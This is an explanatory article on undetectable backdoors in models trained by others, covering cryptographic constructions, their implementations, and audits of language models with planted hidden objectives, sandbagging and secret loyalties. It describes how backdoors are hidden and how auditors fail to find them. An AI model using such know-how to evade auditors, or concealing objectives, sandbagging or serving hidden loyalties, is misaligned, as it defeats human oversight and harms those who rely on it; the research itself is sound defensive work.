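# Undetectable backdoors and trust in models trained by others

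## Models trained by someone else, and what a recipient can check

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a planted mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output by making a small change to its input. The model works as advertised for everyone else. Whoever trains a model is best placed to plant a backdoor in it, and many organizations now rely on models that others trained.

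Researchers have worked on backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017. For several years, they alternated between publishing ways to hide backdoors and ways to find them. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the finished model will find.

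The main example in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" is a bank that hires an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and outputs "approve" or "deny". The bank tests the finished classifier on applications it held back from Snoogle and counts the errors. This check is easy to run, and it makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applicants. But the bank learns very little from it about rare inputs, including those that somebody designed to be rare.

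Suppose Snoogle has built the classifier so that a secret adjustment to an application, say to the last few digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. Snoogle could then sell the bank's customers a "profile-cleaning" service. An applicant who wants $20,000 pays a fee, learns to ask for $20,013.57 instead, and gets the loan. Snoogle needs no access to the bank's computers after delivery, because the mechanism is built into the classifier. It could also sell the secret itself. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a version in which the holder of the secret can flip the decision on any customer's record, so the holder could also turn an approval into a denial for anyone whose application they could alter.

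Here, Snoogle is the trainer, which trains and delivers the model, and the bank is the recipient, which relies on it. An auditor is anyone who examines the model or its training on behalf of the recipient, a regulator or the public.

### Renting, buying and downloading

How much a recipient can check depends on how much of the work it delegated. It delegates least when it only rents computing power. In that case, it knows exactly which model it wants, writes the training program, supplies the data, and pays someone with more machines to run the program. It can then inspect the delivered model to see whether the architecture matches the order, and demand evidence that the provider ran the program as written.

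A recipient that relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power is in a weaker position. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the typical case, in which a company with no machine learning experts hands over its data without specifying what kind of network to build or how to train it, then tests the result on new data. Even if the trainer could prove that it had run its program exactly as written, the proof would give limited assurance, because the trainer also wrote the program. Somebody would still have to judge whether the program inserts a backdoor, and the company hired the trainer because it lacked that expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues see verified computation as a possible remedy when the provider supplies only computing power, but they call the case where it also supplies expertise "considerably harder" and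 leave it to future work.

Some recipients download a finished model, which is now routine in software engineering. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into lists of numbers that a search system can compare, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, so the number of separate recipients must be far smaller, but a flaw in a model like that would reach a great many products.

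People who download models mostly choose them by the publisher's name. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 users of Hugging Face, the largest public registry of models. Three said they reused models because they lacked the computing resources to train their own. Most fine-tuned a published model, training it a little further on their own data. They commonly chose models from firms such as Google and Meta because they believed those firms clean their data carefully. They also wanted details of the dataset and logs of the training run, but often could not get them. The sample is small and the registry has grown a great deal since, but the complaint about missing information still applies.

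Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. So the downloader's position is nearly the reverse of the renter's. The downloader has every weight (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and can study them without a time limit, but usually knows little about how they were produced and has no contract under which to ask.

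### Train, Backdoor and Activate

To say precisely what the bank fears, Goldwasser and colleagues use three algorithms.

- Train is the honest training procedure. It draws labeled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h, a function that maps each input x to +1 or −1. For the bank, +1 is "approve" and −1 is "deny".
- Backdoor is the dishonest training procedure. It draws on the same source of data and returns two things: a classifier ĥ, which goes to the recipient, and a backdoor key, bk, which the trainer keeps.
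- Activate takes an input x and the backdoor key and returns an altered input x′, which must satisfy two conditions:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ  and  ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x)

The first condition keeps the altered input x′ within a distance γ of the original x, under whatever measure of distance suits the data. The second condition is that the output flips. The change from x to x′ is the trigger. It can differ from one input to the next, so the trainer needs an algorithm to compute it and cannot always rely on one fixed password.

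A backdoor could satisfy both conditions and still be easy to find, for example if it were a line of code that any programmer would spot. Undetectability is a separate requirement that no efficient test can tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns.

Imagine an auditor with a test, A, of any kind at all. The auditor runs A on a classifier, and A outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". Both training procedures involve chance, so the same procedure run twice gives two different classifiers, and what matters is how often A outputs 1 on each sort. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

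|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(ĥ) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

If a test flags 3 in 100 honest classifiers, it also flags 3 in 100 backdoored ones, apart from a negligible difference. A test that flagged every backdoored classifier would also flag practically every honest one. The statement covers even tests that nobody has invented yet, which earlier work on hiding and detecting backdoors did not.

The security parameter n is a number the trainer chooses, and it corresponds roughly to the length of the secret. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A quantity is "negligible", written negl(n), if it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n¹⁰⁰ and every other fraction of that form as n grows. For example, the chance of guessing n coin flips correctly, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. At n = 128 it is about 3 in 10³⁹.

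The guarantee covers only efficient tests, so an auditor with unlimited computing power might well find the backdoor, just as they could break most encryption. Some backdoors have a stronger property, statistical undetectability, which means that the honest and backdoored models are so close in distribution that even unlimited computation barely separates them. The guarantee also rests on unproved assumptions, the weakest of which is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs this assumption, so its failure would be much more disruptive than a bad loan book.

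The definition is also relative to Train, since undetectable means indistinguishable from the output of that particular honest procedure. So if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must as well, or the bank could tell them apart by counting errors. It also follows that triggered inputs almost never turn up in ordinary data. A recipient who rented computing power wrote Train and so knows what it is, but one who bought the recipe does not know, and may be unable to say what an honest model for its problem would look like.

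Detection also depends on what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by feeding the model inputs and reading its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even when the auditor has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any classifier. Their white-box result covers only two kinds of simple network with a single hidden layer, but it is more alarming, because the trainer runs the prescribed program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

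Backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a classifier nobody has tampered with. Adversarial examples are very common. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues argue that if inputs are random strings of n bits and a classifier is wrong on even 1 percent of them, then almost every input lies within roughly √n bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. Anyone can look for these natural examples and find them, but a backdoor can be built so that only someone who holds the key can use it. The change that triggers a backdoor can also be much smaller. For an input with d coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of the natural change at about √d and theirs at about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number the trainer chooses. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1/4, ignoring constant factors, the sizes are 100 and 10. A classifier can also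 have a backdoor even if its honestly trained counterpart would have had no adversarial examples at all.

### Some cryptographic tools

Cryptography supplies the means of hiding a backdoor and also most of the proposed defenses. Six tools come up repeatedly.

A *hash* function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, usually 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

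A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data so that nobody can swap it later. Snoogle could send the bank a hash of its training data before training starts and reveal the data only if a dispute arises. If the data are easy to guess, Snoogle hashes them together with a long random string so that the bank cannot discover them by hashing guesses.

A *Merkle tree* extends this to large collections. One hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The root commits its author to the whole collection, and showing that one record belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes.

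A *digital signature* scheme gives its owner a secret signing key and a public verification key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check one. Seeing many signed messages does not help anyone forge a signature on a new one. Signatures let a recipient confirm who issued a file, and Goldwasser and colleagues also used them to build their black-box backdoor.

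A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A trainer might use one to show that a certain program, run on data with a certain hash, produced a certain model, without revealing the data. The proof would still be valid if the data were bad.

A *seed* is the starting value from which a program derives all its "random" numbers. Training needs these numbers, typically to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Anyone with the seed and the same software can regenerate the whole sequence. A trainer who controls the source of these numbers can influence the finished model in ways that do not show up in the code or the data.

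### The model and the process

A recipient, or an auditor acting for one, might examine the finished model and the process that made it. The finished model can be examined through its answers to queries and, if the recipient has them, its weights. The process consists of the data, the code, the random numbers, the machines and the people who ran them. The bank in the example saw none of the process, and most people who download a model see very little of it. Every recipient can query the model, so the finished model is the natural place to begin.

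## Testing the model's behavior

The bank can test its new classifier on as many loan applications as it likes, but these tests can't feasibly reveal the black-box undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. The backdoor's construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

This backdoor defeats a strong tester, who can choose each input based on earlier answers, run for any length of time that counts as efficient, and know everything about Snoogle's methods except the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker tester, who sees only averages such as the error rate on held-out data. A bank that only counts errors is this weaker kind of tester.

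### A secret check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version of the backdoor. The trainer takes an honestly trained classifier h and attaches a small extra network, which computes n bits from each input and compares them with a secret n-bit string. If every bit matches, the extra network overrides h's answer; otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. If the trainer picked the secret at random, any particular input matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

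Suppose n is 128 and an auditor can run a billion tests a second for a century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so that makes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ tests, or roughly 2⁶¹. Each test has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of a match, so the chance of even one match is about

2⁶¹ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁷

which is around 1 in 10²⁰. A million such auditors working side by side would have a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁴. Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help either. Until the first match, every answer is exactly the one h would have given, so the auditor learns only that the earlier guesses were wrong.

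This version has a weakness for Snoogle, because the secret string is part of the model and anyone who can read the weights could copy it and use the backdoor. Someone who collected enough triggered inputs could also work out the string.

### Replacing the secret string with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a digital signature scheme. The extra network now contains only the public verification key, vk, and Snoogle keeps the signing key. The network reads each input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit that states which answer Snoogle wants; and σ, a stretch of the input long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored classifier is

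ĥ(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ  if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk

ĥ(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ)  otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key. With it, Snoogle can sign any application and write the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is now the length of a signature.

An auditor without the signing key has no efficient way to find an input on which ĥ and h disagree. The two can disagree only where the check accepts, so any such input must contain a valid signature. Finding one without the key would mean forging a signature, and the security of the signature scheme rules out any efficient method of forging. A test that only queries the model gets the same answers from ĥ and h until it reaches an input where they disagree, so no efficient test of this kind can tell them apart.

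The argument still holds if the auditor has a complete copy of ĥ, because the copy contains the verification key but not the signing key, and signature schemes are designed to be secure even when everyone knows the verification key.

The difficulty of forging signatures also explains why the bank's accuracy test comes out the same for ĥ and h. Their error rates can differ by at most the share of ordinary applications on which they disagree. If that share were even one in a million, anyone could forge signatures by drawing a few million ordinary applications and reading off the σ part of each. The share must therefore be negligible, and so must the difference in accuracy.

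Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra tried this on image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a clean classifier scored 92.26 percent, and the version with the signature check scored 92.29 percent on images that carried a signature in the wrong place. On the larger ImageNet collection, both scored 80.11 percent. When the signature was in the right place, accuracy fell to 0.80 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.03 percent on ImageNet. A single wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working.

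One practical limit on the theorem is that the input must be longer than the signature. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, a 64-byte signature fitted into a CIFAR-10 image, but a 2,420-byte signature of a type meant to resist quantum computers did not. The last four digits of a loan amount could not hold either signature, and the bank could try all 10,000 possible endings for a given applicant. Snoogle would need a field with plenty of space, such as long free text or a scanned document.

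The other is time. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only inputs and outputs, not how long the model takes to answer. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, extracting the longer signature from an ImageNet image took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest classifier. A recipient that runs the model on its own machines might well notice that. But Ngo and colleagues expect parallel processing to shorten the delay, and the relative delay shrinks as the classifier grows, so timing is a weak defense for recipients of large models.

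### Non-replicability

Snoogle's customers will see examples of triggered applications, and some may want to make and sell their own. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *non-replicable* if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares an outsider, who has only the model, with a customer, who can also submit any number of inputs to Activate and get back the triggered versions. Each tries to produce two inputs, x and x′, that lie within distance γ of each other and get different answers from ĥ. The customer's x′ must not be one that Activate has already returned. Otherwise the customer could pair an old triggered input with a nearby input and present the pair as new. The backdoor is non-replicable if the customer succeeds no more often than some outsider could, apart from a negligible difference. The comparison is needed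 because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which either party might find without using the backdoor.

The signature construction meets this definition. If the customer's new x′ contains a valid signature, the customer has forged one, which is infeasible. If it does not, the outsider could have found it alone. The outsider generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model, and uses the new signing key to answer the requests that the customer would have sent to Activate. The outsider then follows the customer's method and gets an x′ that also works on the original model, because its effect does not depend on any signature.

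In the loan example, each signature covers one particular application. A customer who buys an altered application cannot copy its signature onto a friend's, and even a thousand customers who pool their applications cannot forge a new signature. This protects Snoogle's income, and it protects the bank a little because other fraudsters cannot learn to use the backdoor by seeing triggered applications. If the bank's fraud team catches a hundred triggered applications, it can investigate those decisions, but it still cannot produce another triggered application or work out which other approvals were bought. By contrast, the white-box undetectable backdoors in the same paper are easy to replicate, because anyone who has one triggered input and its original can recover the key.

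### What someone who reads the weights would see

Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the signature check in this construction, and they say that someone who inspects the network's structure may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. An auditor who recognizes a signature verifier inside a loan classifier has good reason to reject the model, since approving loans does not require one. But even that auditor could not show the bank an application that the model would wrongly approve.

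So the theorem is strongest when the recipient can only query the model, for example through a web service. Someone who downloads the weights can at least look for extra machinery, though this may be hard in a large network because a verifier can take the form of ordinary layers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one based on lattice problems that is only four layers deep, so adding it to a deeper network does not increase that network's depth.

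### Searching language models for planted behavior

In many experiments, auditors search a language model for behavior that researchers planted on purpose. In each case, the researchers planted it by fine-tuning the model on examples or descriptions of the behavior until it appeared, not by inserting a cryptographic backdoor. Behavior learned this way tends to leak. Prompts that resemble the trigger may partly set it off, or the model may describe the behavior when asked in the right way. A signature check does not leak at all, so these experiments test auditors only on easier cases.

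The best-known early work, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), showed that backdoors in language models can persist through safety training, and that training on adversarial prompts can hide them instead of removing them, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Detection methods have improved a good deal since then, though people often cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that such backdoors are close to undetectable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several of these methods. A Microsoft scanner tries to extract memorized training examples and reconstruct the trigger from them. It flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, picked out sleeper-agent models that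 were about to misbehave with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is guessing. Both methods need more than the model's answers. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed triggers, and may miss triggers that vary or triggers whose near matches the trainer has taught the model to ignore.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, which is a strong hint about the trigger, but none of those prompts set off the backdoor. An auditor would have known roughly where to look without having seen the model do anything wrong.

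#### Human auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes a language model that had learned to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to discover it, with different levels of access to the model. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model directly did not work, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, could recover the objective.

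Every team in that exercise was given a model with a hidden problem. A real recipient usually does not know whether there is anything to find, and must avoid accusing honest trainers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built a harder test that included this uncertainty. "Sandbagging" means scoring below one's real ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, all derived from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team gave some models harmless but strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

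The blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to classify five models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Guessing at random would have done slightly better on average.

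The red team did best when it trained a sandbagger to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. A tester who sees only the answers then has little to go on, because they look like those of a model that really is bad at the task. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an exercise with five models and one blue team cannot give reliable error rates. The same kinds of black-box methods mostly worked in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The difference suggests that an audit that catches careless trainers may do very badly against a trainer who knows how it works.

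#### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They chose 14 behaviors, such as a secret preference for one country's interests or false citations on AI safety topics, and planted each in four ways, producing 56 models. They also trained the models not to reveal their behavior when questioned. In each run, the agent investigated one model and submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

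| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
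| Chat, plus steering of the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or modify the model's internals did worse overall, partly because they produced false leads that the agent followed. These results come from one fairly small agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

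How the trainer planted the behavior, which an auditor cannot control, mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had the milder training against disclosure. It was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

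One of the 14 behaviors comes close to a classic backdoor. The models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat. When a helper model had the target model write the user's messages, the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The trigger was a plain fact about the user that appeared repeatedly in training, so the model could reproduce it. In contrast, a model backdoored with the signature construction contains no triggered inputs and cannot generate them.

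Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior in every model, so their figures don't measure false alarms. They also caution that behavior planted by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behavior that arises in other ways.

#### Narrower triggers

Lamerton and Roger tested models with a much more specific hidden behavior. The models favored one politician, to the point of encouraging extreme acts, but only when the user already seemed to hold extreme views that would help that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

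Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors different amounts of information. Some knew only that models can have hidden objectives, others knew to look for a secret loyalty, and others knew the circumstances that triggered it but not whom it served. At each of these three levels, Lamerton and Roger tried five standard questioning techniques on seven models, with 30 answers per technique and model. None of the 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty. Auditors who knew the politician's name did better, but even their most successful method, asking one of the models directly, revealed the loyalty in only 17 percent of answers.

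An automated auditor got unclear results even when it knew both the politician and the circumstances that triggered the behavior. It set off the behavior in 40 percent of 20 audits of the smallest model, but it got similar-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits of the same model before the loyalty was planted. Auditors therefore need an untouched version for comparison, which people who receive a finished model often lack.

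An auditor could conceivably test every pairing of a plausible beneficiary with a plausible circumstance. With 100 of each and 20 audits per pair, this would take 200,000 audits. That would be expensive but within a government's budget, whereas no budget would cover a search for a 128-bit secret.

#### Fine-tuning as a test

The most promising recent approach lets the auditor train the model a little. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehaved, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the instructions implied that no human would review the answers. Each had a control model without the hidden behavior. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack and model, produced the behavior equally often in the models that had it and in their controls.

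They then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, but let only a small, random share of the parameters change. Any model learns the behavior if every parameter can change, and none does if too few can. In between, usually around 3 to 10 percent, the models that already had the hidden behavior learned to show it everywhere much sooner than the controls did. The same method distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using training examples that were only related to the hidden behavior.

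The auditor has to guess the behavior but not the trigger, which is an improvement on prompting. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, so the method might work for recipients who cannot download the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

This method would probably fail against the signature construction. It works because the model has partly learned the planted behavior, and a little training can spread it. The signature check doesn't affect the answer on any input an auditor can produce, so training on those inputs has nothing to amplify.

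## Inspecting the model's weights

"Verifying the weights" can mean checking that the file is the one the trainer released, or studying the numbers inside it for signs of tampering. The first check is quick and reliable, but it doesn't show what the trainer put into the file.

### Hashes and signatures

Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file it stores, so anyone can download a file, compute its hash and compare the two. This catches damaged downloads and files that somebody swapped along the way. It does not help if an attacker controls the page that displays the hash, because the attacker can change both the file and the hash.

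Digital signatures close that gap. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that maintains shared security tools, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model often consists of dozens of files, so the tool hashes each one and signs a list of the hashes. Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing login, such as a company email account, and records it in a public log. The recipient runs the same tool to recompute the hashes and check the signature. Signing is optional, so a missing signature is not evidence of tampering.

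In the loan example, a valid signature proves that the bank has the file that Snoogle signed. If a criminal had altered the classifier on its way to the bank, the check would fail. But the bank is worried about Snoogle itself, which can sign a backdoored classifier as easily as a clean one. If the backdoor is ever discovered, though, the signature makes it hard for Snoogle to claim that the classifier came from someone else.

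Signatures also stop applying once anyone changes the model. If a company fine-tunes a signed model, or compresses it to run on smaller machines, the hashes of the altered files no longer match the signed ones. The company can sign its own version, but the recipient then has to trust both the company and the original trainer.

Registries also scan model files for malicious code, since files in some older formats can run code when opened. These scans do not flag the backdoors described below, which consist of ordinary weights.

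### A backdoor in the random numbers

The signature backdoor adds components to the network that someone reading the weights might recognize. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that add no components and proved them white-box undetectable.

Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007 for training simple classifiers quickly. The network has one hidden layer with m units, and it classifies an input x as

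h(x) = sgn( w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a standard bell curve, one for each coordinate of the input. To compute ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, the network multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The function sgn turns the total into +1 or −1. Honest training draws the gᵢ and bᵢ once, keeps them fixed, and uses the data only to choose the output weights wᵢ.

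A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, except in how it draws the gᵢ. It picks a secret list of numbers, bk, most of them zero, and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half, such as 7.5 or −2.5.

Adding bk to an input then flips the answer. Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 for some unit, so its cosine is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 7.5, adding bk raises 0.1 to 7.6, and the cosine becomes about −0.81. The 7 has no effect because the cosine repeats with every whole number, and the extra half reverses the sign. This happens in all m units, so the total changes sign and "deny" becomes "approve". The flip could fail for an input whose total was already almost zero, but the theorem assumes there are no such inputs.

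An auditor who knew bk could confirm the backdoor by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for a few units and checking that every result has a fractional part of almost exactly .5. Without bk, the auditor has to find one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the input has coordinates. Along that direction, the weights gather in thin, evenly spaced bands, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". But the bands are close together and follow the overall shape of the bell curve, so even in this direction the average and spread of the weights are almost what they would be without a backdoor. Earlier detection tools that look for a direction with unusual spread therefore miss the backdoor.

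#### Why a test would break cryptography

The proof turns any efficient test for the backdoor into a solution to a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where each y is a list of random numbers. Either every z is simply a random number between 0 and 1, or every z follows the rule

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to decide which case it is in. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient way to do this would give an efficient way to find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice (a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions), at least on a quantum computer. Encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on closely related problems being hard to solve.

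Keeping only the pairs in which z is close to one half gives Gaussian pancakes, which are just as hard to tell from ordinary random weights. Suppose an auditor had an efficient test for the backdoor. Someone with weights from an unknown source could finish the training honestly and run the test on the result. Ordinary weights would produce a classifier without a backdoor and pancake weights would produce one with a backdoor, so the test would tell the two kinds of weights apart.

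The result holds even if the trainer publishes the random numbers it used, because those numbers also look random. A bank that rented computing power from Snoogle could check the program, the data and every step of the arithmetic and still receive a backdoored classifier, unless it also made sure the random numbers were generated honestly.

The theorem describes what happens as the networks grow, and its guarantee is weaker for small triggers. The lattice problem in the proof has as many dimensions as bk has nonzero entries. If a trigger changes only 10 of an input's 10,000 coordinates, the lattice problem has only 10 dimensions and is easy to solve. Such a backdoor might still be hard to find, but the theorem does not show that it is.

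#### Trying it out

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor to see whether it needs specialist cryptographic software, and found that two free Python libraries for scientific computing were enough. In a test with 64 input coordinates, 10 of them in the key, the backdoored classifier was right on 68.8 percent of ordinary inputs and a clean one on 68.4 percent. The key flipped 86.9 percent of the answers, and more than 99 percent after a change to one setting. A random fake key flipped about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference between the two classifiers.

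These tests are only weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. They were mostly general checks, such as whether the weights follow a bell curve, and none searched for a secret direction. The largest key had 40 nonzero entries, and Collins and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that keys of such sizes are secure. The experiment does show that planting this backdoor takes only ordinary programming skill.

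Goldwasser and colleagues also mention that using the backdoor could expose it. The key holder adds the same change to every input, so a bank that keeps its past applications might notice the same offset in many unrelated ones. Signature triggers differ from one application to the next, so they leave no such pattern. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

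#### What the key is worth

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) criticize this backdoor because its key gives the owner no special power. Anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the same network than the key provides. The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation. Goldwasser and colleagues compared the size of their trigger with that of natural adversarial examples in general, but did not analyze what an outsider could do to this particular network.

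The undetectability theorem still holds, but the criticism means that Snoogle's customers would not need Snoogle. This does not make the bank any safer. The outsiders' method must work about as well on honestly trained classifiers of this type, because if it worked only on backdoored ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

#### ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which are much more common than cosine units. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The trainer draws the hidden weights with slightly more spread than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Moving an input in that direction increases the output of some hidden units, which can push the network's output over its threshold.

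Finding the extra spread is called *sparse PCA* (sparse principal component analysis). The evidence that it is hard comes from another problem, *planted clique*, which can be pictured as a party where a coin flip decides whether each pair of guests know each other. At some parties, the host has also added a secret group whose members all know one another. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of guests, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether it is there.

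The guarantee is weaker than the one for the cosine network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the best test's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero as the network grows, but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't find

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors described so far by trying every possible key. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a statistically undetectable backdoor, which even that auditor could not reliably detect. It also works in networks with many layers.

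This backdoor lets the key holder change an input a great deal while the model's output stays almost the same, rather than flipping the model's answer. Suppose a bank uses a model to turn each scanned document into a list of numbers, and treats a document as altered if its list has changed. A key holder could alter a document without the system detecting it.

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

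- The first layer is a table of random numbers from a bell curve. It turns the n numbers of the input into a smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two inputs are far apart when they enter these layers, their outputs must be fairly far apart too, and if they are close, their outputs must be close.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values from 0 to 255 in an image.

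The key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. The trainer picks z at random and then draws the first layer, A, so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so they produce nearly the same output.

An honestly trained network almost certainly also has keys like this, because there are 2ⁿ possible keys and a random first layer will send at least a few of them almost to zero. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one. A dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the key first and then a layer that sends it almost to zero, so the trainer knows a weakness that would be unknown in an honest model.

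This leaves only a statistical trace. The dishonest procedure is more likely to produce a layer with many such keys than one with few. If N(A) is the number of keys that a layer A has, the dishonest procedure's probability of producing A is the honest procedure's probability multiplied by the ratio of N(A) to the average of N. When m is much smaller than n, this ratio is close to 1 for nearly all layers.

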